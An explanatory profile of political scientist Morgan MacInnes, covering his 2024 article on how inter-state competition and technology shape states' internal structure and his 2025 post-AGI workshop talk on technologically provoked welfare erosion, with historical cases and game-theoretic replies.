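# Morgan MacInnes: a political scientist on competition between states, technology and citizens' welfare

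## Career, collaborators and the route to questions about AI

Morgan MacInnes is a political scientist at the University of Toronto who studies how competition between states and new technology shape the internal organisation of states and the welfare of the people in them. MacInnes has a small public record, mainly an article and a short talk. "Anarchy as Architect: Competitive Pressure, Technology, and the Internal Structure of States", a theoretical article written with Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, appeared in an international relations journal in December 2024. In July 2025, MacInnes gave the talk, "The History of Technologically Provoked Welfare Erosion", at a workshop on the world after artificial general intelligence. It was based on joint work with Dafoe.

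Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. "Post-AGI" describes the world after such systems exist, when states may depend less on human labour and consent.

The article's vocabulary predates all this. In international relations, anarchy is the absence of any authority above states. It does not mean disorder. Two friendly neighbouring states with an open border still live in anarchy, because no higher power could compel either to stay friendly. This textbook definition is enough for MacInnes's purposes, though Havercroft and Prichard complain in *Anarchy and IR Theory* that most scholars in the discipline rely on it and few have examined the concept closely.

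The "internal structure" in the title covers who rules a state, how it raises resources, and what rights and protections its people have. An institutional form is a type of internal structure that competes with other types, as centralised monarchy and representative democracy have done. Selection is the process by which some forms spread and others disappear, through conquest and collapse or through imitation and reform by governments that see a threat coming. The word comes from biology, but a state, unlike an animal, can change its form and survive.

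### The article and its authors

"Anarchy as Architect" appeared in *International Studies Quarterly*, Volume 68, Issue 4 (December 2024). It is the first of the original articles in the issue, and the others cover familiar topics in the field, such as trade disputes, alliances, civil wars and lending by the International Monetary Fund. No title in the issue mentions AI, including that of MacInnes's article. The full citation on Dafoe's publications page lists the authors as MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe. In political science, a non-alphabetical order like this usually means that the first author did the largest share of the work.

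Both co-authors work on AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and norms can steer the development of AI. Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that in its early years was part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He then moved to Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Dafoe said that he had already been advising two of the laboratory's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and expected to be more useful inside the company. At the time of the interview he was its director of frontier safety and governance, "frontier" being the industry's term for the largest general-purpose models. As of November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page gives his title as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance and lists him as a GovAI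 affiliate.

In the interview, Dafoe gave Garfinkel, GovAI's Executive Director, much of the credit for what the organisation became after Dafoe left. MacInnes is not listed on the GovAI page among the staff, research scholars or affiliates. The page covers only present members, so it doesn't show whether MacInnes once held a fellowship there.

Garfinkel and Dafoe had written together for at least five years before the article with MacInnes came out. Their 2019 paper in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, "How does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?", examined how the relative ease of attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In 2020 they co-wrote, with others, "The Windfall Clause", a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to sharing extraordinary profits. Later joint papers covered the US government's policy tools and the testing of AI models for extreme risks. The pair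 had therefore already worked on both military competition and AI, and the article with MacInnes added the domestic question of what kind of state comes out of the competition.

Dafoe's work on that question predates the collaboration. He was an academic social scientist before he turned to AI, and he says he became interested as an undergraduate in how technology shapes history. He told 80,000 Hours that certain large patterns seemed hard to explain by what anyone had wanted. For example, the economies of Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths within about a decade of their devastation, and the number of transistors on a chip rose so regularly that engineers could forecast it years ahead. Other long trends were unwelcome to the people who lived through them. Dafoe's example is farming, which seems to have left the typical person less healthy.

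An earlier generation of writers, among them Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, had explained such patterns by treating technology as a force with a direction of its own. Historians and sociologists of the next generation objected that a close look at any invention shows people making choices, often among several rival designs and with no idea which would win. They used "technological determinism" mainly as a term of abuse. Dafoe started his doctorate at Cornell, in a department prominent in this later school, and was surprised to hear there that the question he wanted to ask rested on a mistake. In his 2015 article "On Technological Determinism", he tried to defend the question.

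The defence depends on competition. In Dafoe's version of an old saying, technology opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through." If a new technology gives its adopters some advantage, most groups may be free to ignore it at first. But once one group adopts it and grows stronger, the others come under pressure, and in time they either adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Every step is a human decision, as the critics had insisted, but the outcome may be one that few of the people involved would have chosen.

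The 2015 argument was about how technologies spread or disappear through competition. The 2024 article makes a similar argument about ways of organising a state. The dates are consistent with MacInnes having adopted and extended Dafoe's idea, but they do not show who contributed what, and the idea that war makes states is much older than either author.

Dafoe's other academic subject was peace between great powers. Much of the research he took part in was about how a state's domestic politics affect its conduct abroad, including whether democracies fight one another less. In "The Suffragist Peace" (2020), he and three colleagues argued that giving women the vote made democracies slower to go to war. With MacInnes and Garfinkel, he instead studied how rivalry among states affects the institutions that people live under at home.

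### The workshop of July 2025

MacInnes spoke at the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop on 14 July 2025. An attendee's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), list the organisers as David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, and place the event at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main annual meetings of AI researchers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre for the study of technology and society, supported the workshop. Duvenaud holds a chair at the institute and, like MacInnes, is at the University of Toronto. The Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* describes him as an associate professor of computer science and statistics.

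In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers said the purpose was to safeguard human interests once AI surpasses human abilities. They wanted to know which good equilibria, if any, would be stable in such a world. An equilibrium is a situation in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs, so a society that treats people very well might not be stable if some rival could gain by treating them worse.

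One question in the announcement is whether Malthusian conditions make it hard to preserve values that confer no competitive advantage. Conditions are Malthusian when population or competition grows until it uses up every surplus, leaving nothing for things that do not help one survive. MacInnes asked nearly the same question about the history of states, but with protections for citizens in place of values.

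The organisers said they would draw on fields including political theory, history and economics, as well as technical ones such as mechanism design (the design of rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired result). MacInnes was not among the nine speakers they had named by then. The final programme is in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, which lists MacInnes as "University of Toronto, Political Science", with no academic rank, and credits the talk to joint work with Dafoe. It does not mention Garfinkel.

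Of the thirteen speakers in that account, MacInnes is the only one with a political science affiliation. The others came mostly from AI research, policy institutes and non-profit organisations, though one, Kirthana Singh Khurana, was a legal scholar. The recording of MacInnes's talk runs to 13 minutes. Only the talks by Joe Carlsmith and Richard Ngo were longer, and nobody else had more than eight minutes. MacInnes's talk was also the only one for which the organisers arranged a direct reply. The next speaker, Liam Patell, gave the objection. He was from GovAI, which one of MacInnes's co-authors had founded and the other was running. The institute praised the pairing as an example of open debate.

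Duvenaud later gave a general reason for inviting a political scientist to a machine learning conference. He thought that nobody had yet described a plausible course of events in which human interests survive the arrival of AGI, and that no single discipline has the knowledge to find one. He also thought historical parallels useful because they give people something concrete to reason from on an abstract subject. MacInnes's talk was billed as a history, and it compared past episodes with the pressures that AGI might create.

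Duvenaud's later remarks suggest a more specific reason to consult a scholar who studies how states came to have their institutions. He told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to achieve growth. If he is right, a machine that makes people less necessary weakens the reason for treating them well, even if it does exactly what its owners ask. Whether he is right is a question about the history of states, which computer science can do little to answer.

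### From the article to the talk

The talk came about seven months after the article. It dealt with states with AGI rather than states in general, and focused less on how competition changes institutions than on whether the people living under those institutions end up worse off. In print, at least, the general theory came before its application to AGI.

Two of the article's three authors had been working on AI for years when it appeared, so the sequence alone does not show that a scholar of international relations discovered AI. Dafoe had taught a seminar on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2017 and published a research agenda for AI governance in 2018. In 2019 he and Remco Zwetsloot wrote a short piece for *Lawfare*, a website on law and national security, whose title divided the risks from AI into accidents, misuse and "structure". Schaeffer records a similar division in MacInnes's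 talk, between bad technology, bad actors and bad evolution. The resemblance suggests that the talk took part of its framing from an existing discussion among people who work on AI governance, apparently through Dafoe.

The record for MacInnes alone consists of one article and one talk, which is not much evidence of a direction. The workshops have continued, but the organisers have not advertised another contribution from MacInnes. The second, announced as *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, took place in San Diego in December 2025. For the third, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, the organisers reused the name of the first. Their call for applications, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists political science among the contributing fields and political economy as the first theme, with the question of how political systems could adapt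 to a world in which humans are no longer necessary. MacInnes and Dafoe had brought that question to the first workshop ten months earlier, but MacInnes was not among the speakers named in the call, although the list was still open.

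## How competition and technology shape the inside of states

The title of the 2024 article in International Studies Quarterly outlines its thesis that competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. Competitive pressure is the degree to which a state risks losing resources, autonomy or its existence if it does worse than its rivals. The title also describes anarchy as an architect, which is an odd metaphor because architects plan and nobody is in charge under anarchy. It works only if rivalry among states can leave them with one kind of government rather than another without anyone intending it.

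Any theory of this sort depends on rivalry pushing states towards whatever works and on technology changing what works. These pressures must also change who rules and what protections people have, not just weapons and factories. Kenneth Waltz, Hendrik Spruyt and Dafoe have each defended part of this argument separately. Dafoe's solo arguments are not evidence of what he and his two co-authors jointly claim.

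### Why sovereign states won in Europe

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz gave the best-known account of the first step. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, take from him the idea that states face an "evolutionary pressure" to keep raising their productivity and military strength, because nobody protects a state that falls behind. But Waltz said little about what kind of state results. In his theory, international systems differ only in whether a higher authority exists and in how power is distributed among the members, so a city-state and a kingdom of equal strength count as the same.

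Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argued that the differences between forms of political organisation mattered a great deal. Around 1300, Europe had three new forms. France and England were becoming sovereign territorial states, each with one ruler and a fixed border. Northern Italy had city-states such as Venice, which ruled over subject towns. In northern Europe, between 160 and 200 trading towns made up the Hanseatic League, which had no clear head or border. By about 1650 the territorial state had displaced the other two.

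Spruyt thought it begged the question to say that the territorial states won the wars because they were bigger, since the early odds were against them. In the middle of the fifteenth century Venice had 60 per cent more revenue than France. By some estimates Genoa could raise 40,000 men in 1295, while the French standing army after the Hundred Years War numbered about 14,000. Later, the Dutch Republic became a leading power with roughly the population of Venice.

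Spruyt's explanation concerns what a ruler could compel members to do. French kings cut the number of mints from about 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century, which made trade easier and eventually increased tax revenue. The Hanseatic towns never agreed on a currency, and any town could decline to ratify a treaty the league had negotiated. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of member towns to tell which ships were entitled to the league's privileges. The league refused because it feared that England would target its members one by one, but keeping its membership secret made it hard for foreign governments to rely on the league.

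The losing forms disappeared mostly by means other than conquest. Territorial rulers encroached on the league's towns, but no single defeat ended it. German princes copied the administration of territorial states. Some towns left the league for a prince's protection, and others became small states. Recognition by other powers also mattered. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the league but admitted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as separate members, and these cities stayed independent long afterwards.

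This history supports the idea that internal organisation decides which states last, although some very weak states survived simply because their neighbours would deal with states of their kind. Spruyt claimed only that the sovereign state did better than two rivals that existed at the time, not that it was the best possible form.

In Spruyt's account, competition favoured states with a central authority that could speak for its subjects, whether or not those subjects had a say in government. Absolutist France and parliamentary England both met this standard. He suggested, more tentatively, that having many states side by side gave people some protection, because a ruler who pressed them too hard might lose them to a neighbour, as France lost the Huguenots, its Protestant minority. If so, the same anarchy that rewards efficient extraction can also limit it, at least where people can leave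 and rulers want to keep them.

### Dafoe's account of the mechanism

Spruyt compared institutions and said little about technology, whereas Dafoe started from it. Dafoe's argument that competition pushes societies to adopt what technology makes possible rests on what he calls levels of selection. He told 80,000 Hours that what a few people build in a workshop depends mostly on their ideas. A whole way of living needs resources to sustain itself and spread, so it has to compete with others for land and capital, and eventually it faces a neighbour with an army. In his thesis, he placed the natural environment above these levels, because a society could beat all its rivals and still ruin the land it depended on.

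Most of this pressure acts without a war. Dafoe explains how with "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation. Engineers test wings in wind tunnels so that bad designs fail there instead of in a crash. Governments can similarly imagine what a stronger rival would do to them and reform first. The idea explains how competition could shape states in long periods of peace, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any reform can be redescribed as a response to a threat somebody had in mind.

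In one of Dafoe's examples, Britain had many local electricity systems, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its decentralised politics. Dafoe says they lasted until the Second World War made them too costly and the country moved towards a national grid. But in 1926, well before that war, Parliament created the board that built the grid. Britain did replace a system that suited its politics with a more efficient one, but the example is weak evidence that war forced the change.

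### Japan, 1600 to 1868

Dafoe's own argument relies most on Japan. He looked for a society that had deliberately gone against what military and economic competition seemed to require, and found one in Japan under the Tokugawa, the family of shoguns who ruled for some 250 years. At the start of the period the Japanese had firearms and had used them on a large scale. The shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Gunsmiths still made matchlocks in small numbers, so Dafoe overstates the change when he says the country lost the technology. But under a feudal order with the samurai at the top, Japan did let its guns fall far behind those of Europe.

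Japan could have joined the competition that the theory describes, but it was able to stay out because no nearby power was in a position to punish it. Spruyt remarks that a policy of isolation like that of the Tokugawa was impossible in Europe.

Meanwhile, other countries developed new technology, and Japan fell further behind. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He said he would come back for the answer, and when the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he replied that he would bring more. The United States was now using its technology to put pressure on Japan, through a demonstration and a threat but without an invasion.

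Japan then changed its internal structure as well as its equipment. Rival groups fought for fifteen years over how to respond, until the Meiji Restoration of 1868 ended the shogunate and restored rule in the emperor's name. The new government set out to modernise and sent people abroad to learn the industrial arts. Within several decades Japan could contest control of Asia with the United States and Britain. In *War, Trade, and State Formation*, Spruyt treats this as typical of the world beyond Europe, where states formed under strong outside pressure and in far less time than in Europe.

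Perry's ships made the old order untenable, but they did not determine what replaced it. The fifteen years of conflict suggest that several arrangements were possible, and Japan proved able to industrialise under an ancient monarchy. Competition seems to have shaped the state here by ruling out some forms of government. That is a weaker influence than designing the state, though quite a strong one if few forms are left.

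Rob Wiblin, interviewing Dafoe, suggested that geography mattered because Japan is an island and hard to invade, and Dafoe agreed. Wiblin thought that if Japan had been on the Asian steppe, its rulers would have felt constantly in danger and could not have got away with two centuries of neglect. The sea protected Japan until it had fallen too far behind for the sea to help. The pressure on a state therefore depends on how much stronger its rivals are and how easily they can reach it. Technology can change both, as the steamship did. A theory that predicted steady convergence among all states under anarchy would be wrong about Tokugawa Japan for two hundred years. Allowing for shelter corrects this, but anyone using the theory must then specify in advance how much shelter is enough.

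Dafoe likes the case because it is clear-cut, and he admits that few others are. Countries usually copy their neighbours for several reasons at once, and it is hard to tell whether they copy powerful ones out of admiration or fear.

### Do people choose their technologies?

The historians and sociologists who rejected technological determinism would have little trouble explaining Japan. On their view, usually called social constructivism, people there chose first to restrict guns and then to modernise. The objection to determinism is also moral, because someone who says that a technology is coming anyway, or that rivals leave no alternative, may be excusing a decision that could have gone differently. Dafoe recognises that people now make this criticism of talk about AGI.

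He replies that the two sides study different scales. In his reading of the literature, scholars who examine particular decisions up close tend to conclude that individuals and ideas matter most, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that no one chose. He compares this to an imaginary science of waves. Some researchers study wind and others study the splash from thrown rocks, and both can show exactly how their causes work. A third travels the world and notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this "Moon determinism" merely because the third researcher cannot yet explain how the Moon pulls on water. Likewise, wars are common over the long run of history but rare in any given week, so a close study of one invention will usually not include a war.

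This is a good answer to the charge that large patterns must be illusions, but it does not show that competition produces them. Dafoe concedes that one could equally credit an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness, which people hold for its own sake. Gravity vindicated the claim about the Moon, and Dafoe proposes military and economic competition for the same role. To distinguish competition from ideology as the cause, one would want to see whether behaviour changes when the amount of competition does.

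Dafoe also separates his claim from others that go by the same name. Some of these link technology to political structure without involving competition between states. The Paris boulevards made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot, so the street plan strengthened the government. Langdon Winner argued that nuclear power favours authoritarian politics because it needs central control and heavy security, whereas wind and solar power can be run locally. A constructivist can accept the boulevards example, since somebody designed them for a purpose. Winner's argument is closer to the subject of the 2024 article, but it concerns what a technology requires of a state once adopted. It does not explain why a state that disliked the requirement would adopt the technology, while competition between states offers a reason.

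### Two centuries of technology adoption

Milner and Solstad provide the large-scale test that the interview lacks. They wanted to explain why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods, while adoption is slow everywhere in others. New technology usually threatens someone's business, and those who stand to lose lobby against it. In their formal model, a government weighs support from firms that oppose a technology against support from consumers who want it. With probability *p*, the government also falls into a dispute with another country, whose strength is drawn at random from between −γ and γ. The competitiveness of the system is *p*/γ, which rises when disputes are more likely or when countries are closer in strength. The more competitive the system, the more the government supports the technology, because a better-equipped country is safer in a dispute.

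To test this they needed a measure of how concentrated power is in the world. They used a standard index:

concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here *n* is the number of states and π is each state's average share of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. They use low concentration as a measure of strong competition, and they show in an appendix that it is associated with more wars and armed disputes.

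To measure adoption, they tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They calculated the yearly growth in units per person and dropped each technology once it became outdated, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not count as backward. Their main analysis has over 80,000 observations. When concentration falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in use rises from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. This effect is larger than the ones they found for civil war, interstate war or a comparable change in how democratic a country is. It is about a fifth larger when they leave out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against an enemy.

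The whole model explains only about 9 per cent of the variation among individual countries and technologies, but concentration alone explains about 40 per cent of the variation in yearly world averages. One would expect roughly this from Dafoe's remarks about scale, although averaging removes a lot of local noise whichever theory is right. Changes in concentration also help to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. Milner and Solstad present this only as evidence about timing. Their measure of power includes steel and energy, which themselves reflect technology, but the result holds without them.

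Their historical case is Sweden, where parliament had refused state funding for railways for more than 25 years. In October 1853, about three months after Perry reached Japan, the Crimean War broke out. Swedish politicians did not at first fear an attack, but they worried about what a war among the great powers might lead to. They soon approved large public investment in railways, which Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, compared to fortifications. The danger was new, but the military uses of railways had been known for years. By the early 1870s railway building took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

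This is good evidence that competition leads states to adopt technology. It also counts against the purely ideological explanation, unless ideologies happen to rise and fall with the distribution of power. The evidence that competition and technology change the internal structure of states is weaker. Milner and Solstad include a country's type of government only as a control, and find that more democratic countries adopt technology somewhat faster. That is an effect of institutions on technology, the reverse of the effect in MacInnes's title. They also leave out organisational innovations, such as new management practices. Sweden comes nearest to showing a change in internal structure, because the state began planning and financing a national network, but it remained the same kind of state.

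Japan does not fit their measure very well either. Perry's leverage came from a huge gap in strength, and in their model a country facing such a gap backs down. Evidently one overwhelming power can create pressure, as can many evenly matched ones, but an index of world concentration captures only the pressure from evenly matched powers.

*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition between states centralises them only under some conditions. Where a state system is dense and independence is worth having, competition produces larger and more centralised states. In sparse systems it produces larger but less centralised empires. Competition can speed up centralisation, but only where rulers already have reasons to govern directly. The paper also questions the familiar idea that war drives rulers to extract more from their subjects, arguing that leaders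 try to maximise their resources whether or not they face a foreign threat. If these findings are right, competition can push internal structures in opposite directions, so a theory that derives institutions from anarchy has to specify the setting first.

### Weaker military competition today

Wiblin told Dafoe it was hard to believe that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, chooses its housing policy or the layout of its cities for fear that France will invade. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, that the world has much more of a common culture than it did a century ago, and that this can change selection at the higher level. But he did not think it had disappeared. A warning that the country is losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics in Britain, the United States and almost everywhere else.

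The concession matters more for institutions than for technology. Firms will keep adopting profitable technology even without a military threat, but a government that is safe from its neighbours can keep an inefficient constitution for a long time, as the small German states did. Economic rivalry might replace some of the military pressure, though losing market share seldom ends a state. Milner and Solstad's result holds for the years 1900 to 2000 taken alone, but that period includes both world wars, so it cannot show how much of the pressure remains in the quieter decades since 1945.

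## Whether competition after AGI would erode people's welfare

In a talk, MacInnes describes three routes to a bad future with AI. Two are familiar worries: bad technology, where a machine does harm that nobody intended, and bad actors, where somebody uses a working machine to do harm on purpose. The third is bad evolution, which can happen even when the machines work and nobody intends harm. Governments that would rather treat people well face rivals that gain an advantage by treating people worse, and the worse treatment spreads.

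In Schaeffer's notes the argument for bad evolution runs as follows:

- The institutional form of a society affects the wellbeing of the people in it.
- The institutional form also affects how well the society competes.
- Human institutions therefore undergo a process of selection over time.

MacInnes concluded that, when competition is strong enough, a seemingly benign technology can lower people's wellbeing by giving an advantage to institutions that limit that wellbeing. This is the "welfare erosion" in the talk's title. It can happen even if the technology doesn't hurt anyone directly. For instance, cheap record-keeping saves everyone some paperwork, but it might also let a government run a system of forced labour that was once too expensive to police.

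### How more choice can leave people worse off

The 2024 article models the same idea. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine adapt the model in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about what happens when powerful institutions no longer need people. The model starts from all the societies that existing technology makes possible, each with some level of welfare and competitiveness. States cannot choose freely among them, because a society that is too uncompetitive does not survive.

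A new technology makes new kinds of society possible. If some of them are both good for people and competitive, states can adopt them and welfare rises. But the most competitive ones may be bad for people. They then raise the standard every state has to meet, so some societies that used to survive no longer can. People may end up worse off even though the same technology also made possible a better society than any before it.

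This can be put in symbols, though they are not the article's own. Let *W*(*s*) be the welfare of a society *s*, *C*(*s*) its competitiveness, and *k* the distance by which a state can trail the most competitive society and still survive. The best welfare that can last is then

max *W*(*s*), subject to *C*(*s*) ≥ *C*max − *k*

New technology gives states more societies to choose from, which can only help people's welfare, but it may also raise *C*max, which can only hurt it. *k* is small when competition is strong. Tokugawa Japan had a large *k* while the sea protected it, but steamships made *k* smaller. If *k* is large enough, a state can ignore how its rivals have changed, so new technology doesn't harm its people by raising *C*max.

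### Bronze, iron and AGI

The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that MacInnes drew parallels with past episodes, but does not name them. According to Drago and Laine, one of the article's examples is ancient metalworking. Bronze made excellent weapons but was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have them. This elite dominated the battlefield, and power became more centralised. Later, ironworking made it possible to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread out again, and economic inequality fell.

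The two metals suit the argument because neither is harmful in itself, yet similar advances had opposite effects. They are weaker as evidence about wellbeing, because inequality and the concentration of power are at best rough signs of how well people lived, and a change that took centuries has many possible causes. Drago and Laine add a broader pattern from the historian Ian Morris. Almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, whereas industrial states needed educated workers, wealthy consumers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs to work.

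These cases suggest that rulers treat people better when they need many of them. AGI would reduce that need. Rob Wiblin, summarising an interview with Duvenaud, describes citizens who become a liability to the nation once AI can do everything they do more cheaply. They can no longer contribute to the economy, so all they can do is campaign for a larger share of what AI produces. A democracy that tries to preserve its people's rights while millions of them campaign full time may be at a disadvantage against governments that restrict civil liberties.

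How soon this could happen depends partly on cost. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends in hardware and algorithms continue. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI would then resemble iron more than bronze in price. Cheap iron gave ordinary people some power because somebody still had to carry the spear, but cheap AI may not need anybody. Genewein and colleagues allow that many cognitive tasks might still require humans. Those tasks would become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate them would grow.

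### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not from MacInnes. Two institutional forms, one protective and one extractive, each start with half of the world's power. The protective form grows by 2 per cent a year and the extractive form by 1 per cent, perhaps because healthy and educated people produce more. After 100 years, the protective form has grown by a factor of 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.24, and the extractive form by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.70. The extractive form's share of power has fallen from half to 2.70 / (2.70 + 7.24), or about 27 per cent.

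Now suppose that a new technology raises extractive growth to 3 per cent and leaves protective growth alone. From the same equal start, the extractive form multiplies by about 19.22 in a century and its share reaches about 73 per cent. Other cases are easy to work out in the same way:

| Protective growth per year | Extractive growth per year | Extractive share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 27% |
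| 2% | 3% | 73% |
| 3% | 3% | 50% |
| 4% | 3% | 28% |

In the last row, the technology adds two points to the growth of both forms of state, and the result is almost the same as without it. Faster growth in extractive states is therefore not enough to erode welfare. The technology has to help them more than it helps protective states, either because protective states cannot use it as well or because they would have to give up some protections to do so.

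The example also leaves out all interaction between states, including war, trade, alliances and imitation. It allows for no reform, and growth rates stay fixed for a century. In the 73 per cent case, the protective form still grows sevenfold, and nobody living under it becomes poorer. Its people lose only if the extractive states use their larger share to conquer their neighbours or frighten them into changing, and the arithmetic does not show that they would.

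### Platitudes or a mistake?

Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong, which is understandable. Hardly anyone would deny that serfs and citizens live differently, or that some kinds of government win more wars than others. But these premises are just as compatible with a history in which competition keeps making life better because the institutions that are good for people win. To conclude that competition erodes welfare, MacInnes must also claim that the winning institutions are sometimes the ones that are worse for people.

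The conclusion is only that competition can erode welfare, so one clear case would be enough to prove it. Duvenaud's account in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* (2025) is similarly limited to the claim that competitive pressure "sometimes" forces states to treat their citizens badly, which is close to a platitude. The stronger claim that AGI will erode welfare needs much more support from each premise.

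Wellbeing depends on wealth and medicine as well as institutions, so people might be better off overall under worse institutions if technology made them rich enough. Drago and Laine reply that competition has no natural stopping point, since international tensions have risen lately in the richest period in history. They also doubt that people without power would stay comfortable for long. Their reply gives reason to doubt that abundance will end rivalry, but it does not show that people would be poor. A rich but powerless population might live better than people do today for quite some time. According to Duvenaud, the best existing plan for the world after AGI amounts to asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold.

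Spruyt's history supports the claim that institutions affect how well states compete, but the direction of the effect is harder to establish. Drago and Laine think competitiveness now goes together remarkably well with liberal democracy, the rule of law, education and prosperity, but that no law of nature guarantees this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, remarked that people draw confidence in liberal arrangements from about a hundred years of data. He called this "a little underpowered" as a study of all possible political strategies. It is even weaker as evidence about AGI, because states needed human workers throughout that period.

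The legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues the opposite about AI regulation. It cites nuclear power and biotechnology as precedents and argues that nations can gain an advantage without giving up governance, because the only advantage worth having is the ability to deploy powerful technology while managing its risks. This is plausible for rules that prevent accidents, since governments have their own reasons to want such rules. It's harder to see how the same reasoning would protect pensions or the right to protest in a state that didn't need the people who rely on them.

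Genewein and colleagues take the less hopeful view, and theirs is one of the few works from 2026 to mention MacInnes by name. They discuss whether regulation could slow AI down, and cite the article for the possibility that competition would override such regulation. Dafoe is an author of both works, so the citation is not an independent assessment of the theory. It also concerns the pace of AI rather than how states treat their people.

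Selection also needs enough competition, and military competition has weakened since the world wars. In an evolutionary model of competing states, the economists Levine and Modica find that a single state dominates a region less of the time when outside powers are stronger. England had about 8 per cent of the population of continental Europe, while Mongolia had less than half a per cent of China's. On this account, Europe's rivalries lasted partly because there was usually an offshore power to sustain them.

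AGI might erode people's welfare even without competition between states. If leaders try to maximise their resources whatever the foreign threat, as *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* suggests, a ruler with AGI might neglect people simply because they are no longer useful. Duvenaud's argument that states treated citizens well because they needed them also applies to a country alone in the world. The remedy would depend on the cause. Treaties might help against pressure from abroad, but people would need constitutional limits at home to protect them from an unconstrained ruler. To show that competition is the cause, MacInnes would need cases in which governments with such limits loosened them because of a rival.

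### Patell's reply: two states can hold back

A reply to MacInnes came from Liam Patell, who works on national security strategy and international competition and has a graduate degree in philosophy from Oxford, according to GovAI's *Liam Patell* page. The reply used evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of which strategies spread or persist when the more successful ones multiply or are imitated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, the field began in biology, with the realisation that the fitness of a trait can depend on how common other traits are. The fitness of an institution may likewise depend on how common other institutions are. In the worked example above, extraction yields 3 per cent regardless of what other states do, but in a game the reward for extraction depends on how they respond.

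According to Duvenaud's summary, Patell found that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare. The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes the result slightly more broadly, giving two states as an example of the conditions under which such equilibria can emerge. Patell has not published the model, but has a paper in progress whose working title calls cooperation a bulwark.

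A textbook repeated game, which may differ from Patell's, shows how cooperation could do this. Each year two governments choose whether to protect their people or squeeze them for a competitive advantage. If both protect, each gets a payoff of 3, which counts both its security and its people's welfare. If both squeeze, each gets 1, since the advantages cancel out and the people suffer. If only one squeezes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the game lasted only one year, each government would do better by squeezing, whatever the other did.

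But suppose the game repeats every year, and each government protects its people until the other government squeezes its own, then squeezes forever. Let δ be the weight each government gives next year relative to this one. Protecting forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Squeezing now is worth 5 this year and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Protecting is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2, so two reasonably patient governments can keep protecting their people without any authority above them.

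The arrangement is harder to maintain with more states because it relies on detecting and punishing breaches. If there are only two states, each knows who broke the arrangement and can respond without threatening anyone else. But if one of twenty breaks it, a government that responds by cutting its own people's welfare also threatens eighteen others that did nothing wrong. A breach is also more likely when there are more states. If each state independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back in a given year, the chance that all of them do is about 90 per cent for two states but only about 36 per cent for twenty.

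In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), two states repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting military competition, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows, because a state that arms too little makes attacking it worthwhile. If arms come at the people's expense, the model suggests that cooperation can protect their welfare only up to that limit.

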